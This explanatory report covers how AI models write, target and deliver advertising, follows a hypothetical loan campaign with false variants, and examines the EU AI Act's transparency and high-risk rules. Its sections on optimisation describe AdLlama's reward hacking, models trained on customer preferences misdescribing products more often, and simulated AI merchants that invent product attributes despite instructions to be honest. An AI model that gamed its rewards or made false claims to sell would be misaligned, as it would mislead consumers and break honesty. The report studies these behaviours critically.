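# Oversight of AI systems that influence people through advertising and marketing software

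## How AI in marketing software reaches people who never use it

Online advertising depends on software that chooses which advertisement to show each time a space opens on someone's screen. In the last few years, the large advertising companies have added AI models that also write and draw the advertisements. A business states its goal, such as sales or loan applications, and supplies a budget and some material, and the software does much of the rest. The people who see the advertisements have no account with this software and may not know it exists.

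A *back-end marketing system* is an AI system that a business uses to make, target or deliver marketing, and that does not exchange messages with the people who see the result. A model that writes a shop's banner advertisements is one, but a chatbot on the shop's website is not, because customers talk to it. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $63.1 billion from advertising (AlphaSense, *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, 2026), and Google earned about $82 billion (Rijo, *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*, 2026). Only part of that money pays for advertisements that a model wrote or drew, but at both companies AI helps choose who sees which advertisements.

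In advertising, a *creative* is the text, image, audio or video of an advertisement, and a *variant* is one of many versions of the same advertisement, whether a person or a model made it. *Targeting* is the choice, by the advertiser or by software, of the people who may see an advertisement. *Delivery* is the platform's automated decision about which of those people do see it, and each showing to one person is an *impression*. If an advertiser targets every adult in Germany with a budget that pays for only 50,000 impressions, the platform's software picks the few who see the advertisement.

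### The loan campaign

In a hypothetical case, a lender sells debt-consolidation loans, which borrowers use to pay off several old debts. An employee uploads one picture and the headline "One loan, one monthly payment" to an advertising tool. The tool makes 200 variants, and nobody at the lender reads them all. Four falsely claim that applying for the loan stops debt collection. An application doesn't bind the borrower's existing creditors, who can keep phoning and suing.

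This can happen without malice or even unusual carelessness. Even if the employee reads 20 variants picked at random, she has about a 65% chance of missing all four false ones. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would have to read 105, more than half the batch, and if she caught only one, three would remain. The lender could have someone read all 200 short texts in perhaps an hour, but it would have to repeat the work for every new batch, and saving that labour is much of the reason for buying the tool.

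### Down the pipeline

The *pipeline* is the chain from the AI model, through marketing software, advertiser and delivery system, to the person who sees the result. It begins with a *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, which can do many tasks and which companies build into their products. For the loan campaign, the model receives the headline, the picture and an instruction to produce alternatives, and it returns text and images. Its developer can see, at most, a request for advertising copy about loans and the reply, and may keep a log of both for a time, depending on its contract with the customer. An outside developer does not ordinarily learn who later saw the copy or what they did in response.

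Sometimes the company that develops the AI model also owns the marketing tool and the system that delivers the ads, as Google and Meta do. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors the company was applying its Gemini models "really across our entire ads infrastructure". Meta (2026) told investors in July that its image model, Muse Image, can analyse pictures, improve its own work and produce better variations from an advertiser's input.

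Marketing software sits between the model and the advertiser. It turns a brief with little detail into detailed instructions, sorts the model's output and fits it to the formats that platforms accept. Fast Company Middle East's *How to make sense of Meta's growing AI-powered advertising machine* describes a Meta feature that starts from a single product picture. For a pair of headphones, it can make one image about style, one about sound quality for audiophiles and one about comfort for travellers. The advertiser sees previews, while the software's vendor can store the instructions, the settings and every variant, including those that never ran.

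Next the advertiser, or an agency on its behalf, sets the objective, budget and audience limits, and approves the advertisement itself. This is the only point in the chain where a person is supposed to look at the advertisement before the public does, but the approved version is not always the one that runs. Luís Rijo, founder of the trade news site PPC Land, reports one case in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026). The online bookseller Bookshop.org found a drawing in one of its Meta advertisements that none of its staff had made. Meta's generative AI had added it to the human-designed original because an update to the bookseller's account had switched that feature on. Exverus, a digital agency, described translated copy and generated images appearing in campaigns where nobody had enabled those features. These complaints come from a few advertisers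 and don't show how often this happens, but they do show that an advertiser may not know what is in its own advertisement.

The advertiser mostly gets back totals for impressions, clicks, cost, and *conversions* (the purchases or applications it is paying for). It does not get a list of the people who saw variant 137.

The AI has the most to decide at the delivery step. The software first retrieves a manageable set of candidates from a vast stock of advertisements, then ranks them for one person. Meta's retrieval system is called Andromeda, and its ranking model, GEM, uses a person's whole history of advertisement interactions and purchases. In July 2026 Meta announced that language models now process the advertisements and the person's preferences together to predict the best match, instead of scoring every possible advertisement separately. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering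 but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, Meta also identifies the openings most likely to lead to a conversion and sends those to more powerful models at the moment of serving.

An auction then settles the matter in a fraction of a second, and the highest bid need not win. In outline, Meta computes for each candidate

total value = bid × estimated probability of the wanted action + a score for the advertisement's quality.

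In a made-up example that ignores quality, the lender bids €40 for a completed application and a shoe shop bids €12 for a sale. For a woman who has recently tapped several advertisements about debt, the software estimates a 0.5% chance of an application and a 1% chance of a shoe sale. The lender's offer is therefore worth 20 cents and the shop's 12, so she sees the loan. Her neighbour has never tapped such an advertisement, and the software estimates a 0.1% chance that she will apply. That reduces the lender's offer to 4 cents, so she sees the shoes. Both women were in the lender's target audience, and neither the lender nor the shop chose between them. The estimate can also differ between variants, so the four false variants, which make up 2% of the batch, may receive more or less than 2% of the impressions.

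Only the platform can watch this happening. It has to record impressions and clicks, at least for billing, and advertisers send it data about purchases on their own sites. It is less clear whether anyone inside the company could explain why a particular woman saw a particular variant. Engineers can inspect the inputs and the scores, but a large model's score doesn't explain much about why she was shown that variant.

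The person at the end sees only one of the 200 variants, probably for a second or two, with a label marking it as an advertisement. She has no record of it unless she takes a screenshot. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads* describes how a reporter found other variants of a Ticketmaster advertisement, which showed an AI-generated family in blue hats going to the World Series. The reporter looked the company up in Facebook's public advertisement library and found more such families, supporting different teams, with many of the same templates and taglines. The reporter still had to presume what determined who saw each version.

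### The main products and how many businesses use them

Meta's Advantage+ began in 2022 as a way to automate shopping campaigns, with models that shift budgets and bids around the clock, and has grown into a suite that can also choose the audience and placement. Adegbola reported in *Meta unveils generative AI tools for automated video, branding, and creative ads* that the Advantage+ creative tools automatically apply a brand's logo, colours and fonts, and can turn still images into video with text and music.

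Meta says the end-to-end version of Advantage+ reached an annual run-rate (current revenue projected over a year) of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's advertising revenue in that quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year, so a little under a third of it seems to come from campaigns that software manages from end to end. In October 2025, Meta (2025) gave a figure of $60 billion for its end-to-end AI tools.

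The counts of users are larger and harder to interpret. PPC Land (2026) reported after the first quarter that the number of advertisers using Meta's generative creative tools had grown from 4 million to 8 million in a year. In July, Meta said that more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of them. That count could include both firms that generate all their advertising with the tools and firms that once let the software extend a background. Neither the dollar figures nor the user counts measure the share of impressions that carry a model-made creative, which would be the most useful number to have.

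Google sells two comparable products. Performance Max takes a goal, a budget and a set of texts and pictures, assembles advertisements from them and places them across Google's properties, from search results to YouTube. AI Max, an optional layer for search campaigns, matches advertisements to searches that the advertiser never listed and adapts the wording to fit. According to PPC Land (2026), half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max by July 2026, and more than half of Google's small and medium-sized customers were using AI to create or optimise advertising content. Some of the later growth will happen without advertisers choosing it, because Google scheduled an older format, Dynamic Search Ads, for retirement in September 2026, with automatic upgrades to AI Max.

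Other firms sell software for making advertisements but do not own a place to show them. Adobe's GenStudio for Performance Marketing, for example, generates variants from a company's approved images and brand rules and can send the finished advertisements to platforms such as Meta's. If a lender used it, one company would hold the record of how the false sentence was generated, and another would hold the record of who saw it.

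Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors that advertisers will increasingly supply an objective and a means of payment and let the AI "basically figure out everything else", according to 404 Media.

### Interaction, exposure and effect

AI systems can reach people in three ways. Someone who types a question to a chatbot and gets an answer is *interacting* with it, which is what people usually mean by "using AI". Someone who sees a picture or reads a sentence that a system produced is *exposed* to its output. A system's decisions can also *affect* people who see none of its output.

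The last of these is the least intuitive. A haulage firm might advertise for drivers and target every adult within fifty kilometres. The delivery software estimates that women are less likely to tap the advertisement and spends most of the budget on men. A woman who would have applied never learns of the job. A label could not have warned her, because she saw no advertisement to label, and she can hardly complain about one she does not know exists. The loan campaign also affects people through advertisements they do not see. When the lender wins an auction, another advertiser loses it. If that advertiser was a charity offering free debt advice, the woman who saw the false claim was also affected by not seeing the charity's advertisement.

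In practice, exposure to an AI system and interaction with one can overlap. Tapping an advertisement gives the delivery system information that changes what it shows next, though few people would describe this as talking to the system. Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their advertisements, under a plan that Fast Company Middle East described. Google places advertisements inside AI Mode, its conversational search, and in October 2026 it announced advertisements that appear beside the answers to follow-up questions, as Rijo reported. In both cases the person interacts with an AI system but exchanges no messages with the software that picks the advertisement. If she taps an advertisement that opens a chat with a company's sales agent, she goes from seeing the advertisement to interacting with the agent within seconds.

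### Four premises

The case for treating back-end marketing systems as a gap in the oversight of AI rests on four premises:

1. These systems materially influence people.
2. Rules that depend on a conversation or a visible interface miss them.
3. No single party both sees the whole pipeline and answers for it.
4. Outsiders cannot measure the effect.

Company figures give premise 1 some support. Meta credits its newer models with 8.3% more advertisement clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. But conversions can rise because the software gets better at finding people who were about to buy anyway, and companies that sell advertising have an incentive to publish their best numbers. Google claims that its AI campaigns bring 15% more conversions or value, but PPC Land notes that in independent tests from November 2025, AI Max cost more per conversion than the older ways of matching advertisements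 to searches.

Premise 3 looks most doubtful at Meta and Google, which see almost everything. For these companies, it depends on the words "answers for it", and Meta's contract terms of October 2026 reportedly make the advertiser solely responsible for what Meta's AI changes. Premise 4 is so sweeping that one sound measurement from outside would refute it. It would be easier to defend the claim that outsiders can measure some effects on some platforms but not the ones that matter most, and this weaker version might serve the argument nearly as well.

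The main objection is that advertising law already applies whatever tool made the advertisement, so a false promise about debt collection is equally unlawful whether a model or a copywriter writes it. On this view, the lender is responsible for all 200 variants, read or unread, and the problem is a lack of enforcement.

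## What optimising for clicks and sales does to AI-made advertising

Even if the law treats the lender's four false variants exactly as it would a copywriter's lie, two feedback loops in how the software is trained and used could still change how many such claims the lender publishes and how many people see them. In the *training loop*, a developer uses the results of past advertisements to adjust the model that writes new ones. In the *delivery loop*, software shifts impressions towards the finished variants that people click. Either loop can operate without the other, since a lender could run hand-written variants through the delivery loop, and a click-trained model could write an advertisement that runs in only one version.

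### Training a model on past results

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. The advertiser types a text, the model suggests alternatives, and the advertiser picks, edits or ignores them, running at most five versions. Meta's earlier models for this tool learned to imitate advertisements rewritten by a larger model or hired writers, and AdLlama also learned from clicks.

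Meta started with advertisers who had tested several hand-written texts in the same advertisement, with the same picture and the same targeting. Their results gave about 7 million pairs of texts in which one had a higher click rate than the other. The engineers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any text a score, so that the difference between two scores would predict the winner:

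probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two texts with equal scores have even odds of winning, and a one-point lead gives a text a 73% chance. The next stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which AdLlama wrote a text, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring texts more likely. The algorithm subtracted points for length and for drifting too far from the starting model, but not for false claims.

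On pairs of texts it had not seen in training, the reward model picked the one that did better on clicks about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. When training went on too long, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, a failure that researchers call *reward hacking*. To guard against it, Meta's team had people compare samples of the output and used a second reward model trained on different data. Repetition is easy to see, but a fluent, false sentence about debt collection is much harder to notice, and if the second reward model had also been trained on clicks, nothing in that training would lead it to score the sentence lower for being false.

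Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024, giving it to about half of them and an imitation model to the rest. The click rate rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per thousand impressions, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. The figure covers all the direct-response advertisements these advertisers created in the period, including any for which they ignored the model, so a single AdLlama text may have a larger effect than the average suggests. Part of the gain may also come from the delivery system showing the new texts to different people.

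Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, used clicks rather than purchases because purchases are rarer and therefore noisier. They did not report whether the texts were accurate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variants. This suggests that they liked its output, and it also means there is more text to check.

Such training could produce false claims even if every advertisement in the data were true. A US bankruptcy lawyer can truthfully advertise that filing for bankruptcy stops most debt collection. If people in debt click on that promise, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and a model trained on those scores may suggest the same promise for a lender's advertisement, where it would be false.

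Something similar happened on a small scale at the Chinese search company Baidu. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has written descriptions for Baidu's search advertisements since late May 2026. One of its drafts for a seller of electric pianos promised free shipping, which the seller's page did not mention. AdLlama went through the training loop only once, but Baidu updates its click predictor every day with new results. A second model compares each draft with the advertiser's page and flags unsupported phrases, which the writing model then revises.

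Wei and colleagues compared the system with several others. They counted a text as faithful if the advertiser's page supported all the text's claims about the product.

| How the system produced the text | Faithful texts | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted, with no click training | 56% | 7.1% |
| Earlier method, trained on stored preferences | 63% | 7.8% |
| Earlier method, reinforcement learning | 72% | 11.0% |
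| Baidu's previous system | 73% | 12.3% |
| Interactor, next-to-last draft | 80% | 12.5% |
| Interactor, final draft | 87% | 12.4% |

The texts with the highest predicted click rates in the table are among the most faithful, which suggests that training on clicks did not breed falsehoods. This evidence is limited because the click-trained systems also earned rewards for quality, and because the final judge used the same checklist that Baidu used in training. The last two rows give better evidence. Revising the unsupported phrases raised faithfulness by seven percentage points and lowered the predicted click rate by a tenth of a point. So false claims did attract some clicks, but Baidu lost very few by removing them. However, the checker had to tell the writing model which phrase was wrong. When it returned only a pass or a fail, faithfulness fell to 71%.

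For financial advertisements, the final figure was 92%. At that rate, about 15 texts in a batch of 200 would contain something the lender's page does not support, so the assumption of four in the loan campaign seems modest. Baidu's further filter deletes 2.7% of the financial texts before publication. The gap between 8% and 2.7% may mean that some unsupported texts still run, or that the automated judge is too strict. In a sample of 200, the checklist's results matched those of human annotators a little over 80% of the time. Comparing advertisements with the lender's page cannot catch a false promise that appears on the page itself.

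### Shifting impressions towards what people click

The delivery loop can spread a falsehood without any training. Suppose people click the lender's four false variants 3% of the time and the 196 truthful ones 1% of the time. After each round, the software multiplies each variant's share of impressions by its click rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

In a first round of 100,000 impressions, the false variants get 2,000 impressions and 60 clicks, and the truthful ones get 98,000 impressions and 980 clicks. The false variants get 5.8% of the clicks (60 of 1,040), and that becomes their share of impressions in the next round.

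| Adjustments so far | False variants' share of impressions | Click rate of the whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 62% | 2.2% |

The employee asked for loan applications, and nobody asked for deception. The software counted clicks, and her report shows that the campaign's click rate has more than doubled.

The outcome depends entirely on the invented gap between 3% and 1%. If people clicked the false variants 1.1% of the time, those variants' share after four adjustments would be 2.9%. If the claim put people off and the rate were 0.5%, the share would fall to about 0.1%. The loop favours whatever gets clicks, so false variants gain share only when they attract more clicks than true ones. In this campaign they probably would, since a person getting calls from debt collectors has a strong reason to click on a promise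 to stop them. Optimising for completed applications instead of clicks wouldn't help, because the false claim is that *applying* stops collection.

Real software also has to estimate click rates from little data. With 500 impressions each in the first round, a false variant would get about 15 clicks and a truthful one about five, and a few truthful variants would look good by luck. Software often handles this with *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each variant and allocates impressions in proportion to each variant's chance of being the best. Once the false variants' higher click rates were clear, this method would shift impressions to those variants faster than the rule in the illustration.

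*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reports three field experiments at Meta that joined the two loops. A ranking model trained on past tests guided a language model as it rewrote human texts, and Thompson sampling then chose among the results. The largest experiment tested 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by AI, on 5.1 million recipients. The best AI version had a 45% higher open rate than the best human one. The lead was 36% in a second email campaign and 47% in a push notification campaign.

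These effects are large, but they come from comparing the best of 40 AI emails with the best of 10 human ones. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human one, so at least 18 of the AI emails did not. The email that the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from producing many texts cheaply and testing them on millions of recipients, and less of it from the AI's writing skill than readers might conclude from the headline figure.

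This makes batch size important for the loan campaign. If a model makes a false claim in 2% of its texts, a batch of five has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 200 has a 98% chance. In their published prompts, Lee and colleagues ask for texts that would perform better on the chosen measure and don't mention accuracy. People reviewed the candidates before launch, which is feasible with 50 short texts. The researchers doubt that their results carry over to small advertisers or heavily regulated content, and a small lender's loan ads would fall into both categories.

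### Models that compete for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a model that learns from customers' choices starts to misdescribe products. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and asked them to write persuasive sales pitches that stayed true to the descriptions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty customers who chose between two pitches for each product. One training method taught the models to write more like the pitches that most customers preferred. A variant, called text feedback, also taught them to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products.

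The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means contests won. The trained Llama beat its untrained version 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 to about 27 in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% increase raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

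Even the rise from 23 to 27 is within the noise. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the pitches three times. In two of those runs, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches from both the untrained and the trained model. The whole difference comes from the other run, in which it flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

An appendix has better evidence, from simulated customers described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run of the trained model had a higher rate than every run of the untrained one. Misrepresentation rose at least slightly in all eight combinations of model, training method and customer type. But it didn't rise in step with sales, as it should have if false claims were winning the contests. Qwen's sales rose almost eight points with these customers with hardly any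 more misrepresentation, while with the original customers its misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57% and its sales barely moved.

The other weakness is the customers. Some of the original twenty were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. More seriously, none of them could buy a watch case described as silicone, find out that it wasn't, and send it back. El and Zou also asked real people which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and 520 of 925 answers (56%) favoured the trained Llama's pitch. That supports the gain in persuasiveness, at least for stated preferences, but it does not show that people preferred the pitches with false claims.

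A model with no training on sales can also misdescribe products if its instructions push it to beat competitors. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated AI merchants under this pressure, and they fabricated product attributes at rates between 43% and 93%, even though their instructions also told them to be honest. The paper tested six wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning about the penalty to the merchant's reputation helped much, and it worked much less well on Gemma and Llama than on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fabrication rates are many times higher than El and Zou's. The two studies used different measures, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the competitive pressure a vendor writes into its prompts could matter at least as much as the training.

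Pressure to increase clicks and sales may lead to exaggeration more often than to outright lies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports on models that tried to sell sponsored books in shopping chats, not advertisements. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, but made false claims only 3 points more often. Software that optimises for clicks might likewise get most of its gains from exaggeration.

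### AI-written and personalised messages

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether AI-written advertisements appeal to people more than human-written ones. In the first, 400 Americans saw one-line advertisements for an invented phone. Human writers or GPT-3.5 had written each line to suit people who score high on either openness to new experience or neuroticism. When participants chose among the lines, they picked AI-written ones 51.1% of the time and human-written ones 48.9%, which is no real difference.

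The second experiment, with 800 people, used complete advertisements with pictures, and newer models wrote the text. Of the participants, 59.1% preferred the AI's version, an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.37, which is between the usual marks for small and medium. The lead was largest for advertisements that appealed to authority (63%) and almost disappeared for those that claimed the phone was about to sell out (51.5%). However, each group of 200 seems to have judged a single pair of advertisements, so the experiment probably tested only four AI advertisements. One of the researchers had picked these from the output of three models. Participants also could not buy the phone, so the experiment did not measure sales.

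The advertisements in the second experiment were not personalised, so its result is not evidence for tailoring messages to individuals. The first experiment tested tailoring, with mixed results. People high in openness rated the line the AI wrote for them 4.14 out of 5, while everyone else rated it 3.71. People high in neuroticism liked the line meant for them slightly less than others did, though that difference could be due to chance.

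Earlier research is similarly divided. Meguellati and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles did better than generic ones. They also cite Argyle and colleagues, who found only modest gains over a good generic message, and Hackenburg and colleagues, who found limited average gains from matching messages to a type of person.

This evidence weakens the popular idea that AI finds each person's weak spot and writes an ad to exploit it. It is less reassuring about the loan campaign. A promise to stop debt collection appeals to nearly everyone whom collectors are calling, so the wording doesn't need to be tailored to each person. The delivery system only has to find those people, just as it finds likely customers for every advertiser.

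### Influence, deception and harm

Field experiments provide convincing evidence that more people click on or open AI-written text when developers use people's responses to train or select it. The gains range from 6.7% to 47%, but they measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. There is much less evidence about purchases. Baidu's test of Interactor, which covered more than 60 million impressions, raised its advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% interval 0.13% to 1.40%). This means advertisers paid Baidu more, but it doesn't show that people bought more from the advertisers.

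The evidence on deception is weaker. AI systems write unsupported claims often enough to matter, whether or not they are trained on clicks, and a delivery loop will spread those claims if people click them more than truthful ones. It is not known whether people generally do. None of the field experiments checked whether the winning texts were less accurate than the losing ones. Meta and Baidu have the texts and click rates needed to find out.

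The experiments provide almost no evidence about harm, because they measure clicks. A woman who taps a false variant may end up with a loan that is cheaper than the debts it replaced, or she may ignore a letter from a court because she thinks her application has stopped the case. The platform records the same click in both cases, and it records none for a woman who believes the claim, never taps, and stops opening her post. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher would have to connect the variant each woman saw with what later happened to her debts. The platform holds the records of which variant she saw, while the lender, the creditors and the courts hold the records of her debts.

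## Interaction and exposure: where the EU AI Act's transparency duties stop

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, requires companies to tell people about AI in some situations. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and addresses two kinds of company. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the loan campaign, the vendor of the advertising tool is a provider and the lender is a deployer, though the roles are harder to assign when a platform's software changes an advertisement after the lender has approved it.

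Article 50 contains four duties:

| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The system interacts directly with people |
| Mark output so that software can detect its AI origin | Provider | The system generates or alters text, images, audio or video |
| Tell people the system is operating | Deployer | The system infers emotions, or sorts people into categories, from biometric data |
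| Label content visibly as AI-made | Deployer | The content is a deepfake, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest |

A company that breaks one of these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). The biometric duty applies to few advertisements. It would probably cover a shopping-centre screen that guesses the ages of passers-by from their faces, but the loan campaign relies on clicks and uses no biometric data.

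### What counts as interaction

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

According to the Commission, the duty to disclose an interaction applies only to AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Interaction means that information or actions can pass both ways, in an exchange with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". One question and one reply are enough. The interaction is direct if the system itself delivers its output, typically in real time. If a person passes the output on, the recipient is only exposed to it. The Commission gives the example of a customer-service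 worker who drafts her replies with an AI assistant.

The guidelines list systems that fall outside the duty, including recommender systems, spam filters, translation tools, virtual try-on, and back-end decision support systems that people cannot engage with, even though they see the output. Advertising delivery is not on the list, but the Commission would probably treat it like a recommender system, since delivery software also ranks existing items for one person.

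On this reading, nothing in the loan campaign interacts with the borrower. The model's text reaches her because the lender published it, and the delivery system picks an advertisement for her without any exchange between them. Only the lender's employee interacts with the generative software. The duty therefore protects the employee, if it protects anyone, and the vendor could argue that a marketing professional hardly needs to be told that the software is AI.

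The boundary between interaction and exposure is less firm than the list suggests. The Commission accepts physical actions as input and any kind of content as a response. Read literally, those terms cover someone who taps an advertisement about debt and then sees more like it. Only the requirement of a "genuine" exchange and the exclusion of recommender systems keep this case from counting as an interaction.

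Google's AI Max is harder to exclude, because it can adapt an advertisement's wording to what someone has just typed into the search box. That resembles a single question and reply, and the Commission exempts AI-enabled search only where it neither generates nor modifies content. Google could argue that the searcher is addressing the search engine, not the software that rewrites the advertisement, and the guidelines don't settle the point. Similarly, a marketing email system that writes to customers and answers their replies is interacting with them, but one that sends a newsletter nobody can answer probably isn't.

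### Marks that software can read

The duty to mark generated content does apply to back-end systems, because it depends on what a system produces, not on whether it interacts with people. The provider must add a signal that software can detect, such as a watermark or metadata, and ensure that people have a way to detect it. Correcting a text's grammar or translating it does not trigger the duty, but rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change does. Drafts that stay inside an advertising production workflow need no mark, but the final version does. The Commission also exempts some business-to-business software, but only if the output is strictly technical and stays inside the companies concerned, so a tool that makes public advertisements does not qualify.

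Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had extra time to comply, until 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Images and videos that a system made before 2 August need no mark, so an advertisement from July can keep running as it is.

A machine-readable mark changes very little for the person looking at an advertisement. Article 50 requires companies to inform people no later than their first exposure, but the Commission interprets "first exposure" to such a mark as the moment someone decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. Someone who glances at a loan advertisement for two seconds will not do that. Ball, a documentation engineer, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), and points out that a provider can comply in full while the person who receives a marked image learns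 nothing from the mark.

The criticism is fair, but platforms could also read the marks and add their own visible labels, and researchers could use them to count AI-made advertisements. Both uses depend on the marks remaining intact as content passes through the platform. Article 50 does not require companies that only distribute content to preserve marks, although the Commission strongly encourages them to.

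Text is the hardest material to mark. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Uuk reports that the AI developer Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. Text watermarks usually work by slightly shifting the model's choice of words, and a detector needs a fair number of words to distinguish the pattern from chance. A five-word headline such as "One loan, one monthly payment" may therefore be too short. The Commission exempts very short output, such as single words and image captions, but does not say whether this includes headlines.

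Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which dates from June 2026 and covers marking and visible labels. Where the Commission has assessed such a code as adequate, supervisors focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count compliance with it in a company's favour when setting a fine. Other companies must show that they meet their obligations by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

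### Which advertisements need a visible label

Under the Act, a *deepfake* is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles something existing, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people and objects that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic depiction of an invented customer can therefore be a deepfake, even if the advertiser did not mean to deceive anyone.

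Several of the Commission's examples come from advertising. A generated picture of a product is a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look better than it is. A real car against a generated landscape is not a deepfake, as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. The distinction depends on what a buyer relies on, so a background can also mislead. If the generated landscape included a riverbed that the car could never cross, the advertisement would mislead people about how the car can be used.

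A video of mice arguing about cheese needs no label because nobody would take it for real. Labels are required for a generated celebrity influencer, a teleshopping-style video in which simulated customers use the product, and a synthetic influencer who "tests" a sponsored product. Deepfakes in evidently creative or satirical works may carry a more discreet disclosure. Some advertisements qualify for this, but the Commission says the teleshopping video and the influencer's test do not.

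The rule for product pictures will be difficult to apply, because much of advertising photography is making things look better than they are. Article 50 requires no label if a photographer makes a burger look taller with lighting and hidden toothpicks, but it may require one for an equally flattering picture from an image model. Consumer law can deal with misleading pictures however they were made.

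Written claims cannot be deepfakes under the Act, because its definition covers only images, audio and video. A separate duty to label AI-generated text applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission excludes advertising copy and product descriptions unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Even then, a company can omit the label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

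Suppose the lender's uploaded picture is a photograph of a real customer at her kitchen table, and the tool makes three kinds of variant from it:

| Variants | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| 120 with the original photograph and new wording, four of them false | Yes, for the text | No |
| 50 with the real customer in front of a generated living room | Yes | Probably not |
| 30 with a photorealistic customer who does not exist | Yes | Probably yes |

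The lender probably has to label the 30 truthful variants, while the four false ones run without a label. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the rules, which concern where content came from, not whether it is true.

A lawyer might argue that a false promise about debt collection belongs with the claims about health and consumer safety, since the Commission gives those only as examples. If that argument succeeded, the lender would have to label the four variants, because nobody had checked their facts. The borrower would learn from the label that software wrote the sentence, but not that creditors can still sue. If someone at the lender had checked the facts, the exemption from labelling would apply, but the lender should then have removed the false sentence.

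### High-risk systems

The Act imposes heavier duties on *high-risk* systems. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must build in human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission interprets the list. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

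None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Annex III expressly includes systems that place targeted job advertisements. The Commission's reason is that placement determines who finds out about a vacancy, which does not depend on interaction or exposure. The rule could therefore help the woman who never sees the haulage firm's advertisement. The Commission always counts a system that places job advertisements as high-risk if it profiles people. The Commission's draft leaves out advertisements that software places purely by the content of a website, and general advertising of a company as a good employer.

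The classification also depends on the purpose the provider declares, so a platform might say its delivery system is for advertising in general. That defence looks weak if the platform offers job advertising as a product, but the draft does not directly address this case.

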